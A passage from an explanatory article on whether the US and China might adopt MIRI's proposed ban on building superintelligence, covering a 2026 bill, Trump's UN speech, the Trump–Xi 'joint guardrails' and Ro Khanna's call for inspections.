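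Yudkowsky argued for a ban in a magazine essay in 2023, and by 2026 two members of Congress had put one in a bill. The bill is progress toward adoption, but it isn't evidence that Congress would pass such a law or that China would copy it.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

President Trump took nearly the opposite position to MIRI's in his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026. Roll Call reports that he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". He also said the United States was far ahead of China and would stay there. MIRI thinks the winner would die along with everyone else, but a president who expects the winner to benefit has little reason to stop developing superintelligence.

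Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington that same week. The "joint guardrails" that Trump announced after their November meeting don't contradict the earlier speech, though they sound more cooperative. Two countries can agree to keep dangerous models away from terrorists while both race to build superintelligence. China's account of the meeting neither commits Beijing to a halt nor rules one out.

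The guardrails could easily include a joint declaration on cyberattacks, the first step in MIRI's staged path. Inspections would be a much larger step. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called in September for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". But Khanna belongs to the minority party, and neither Trump's remark nor China's account mentions inspections.
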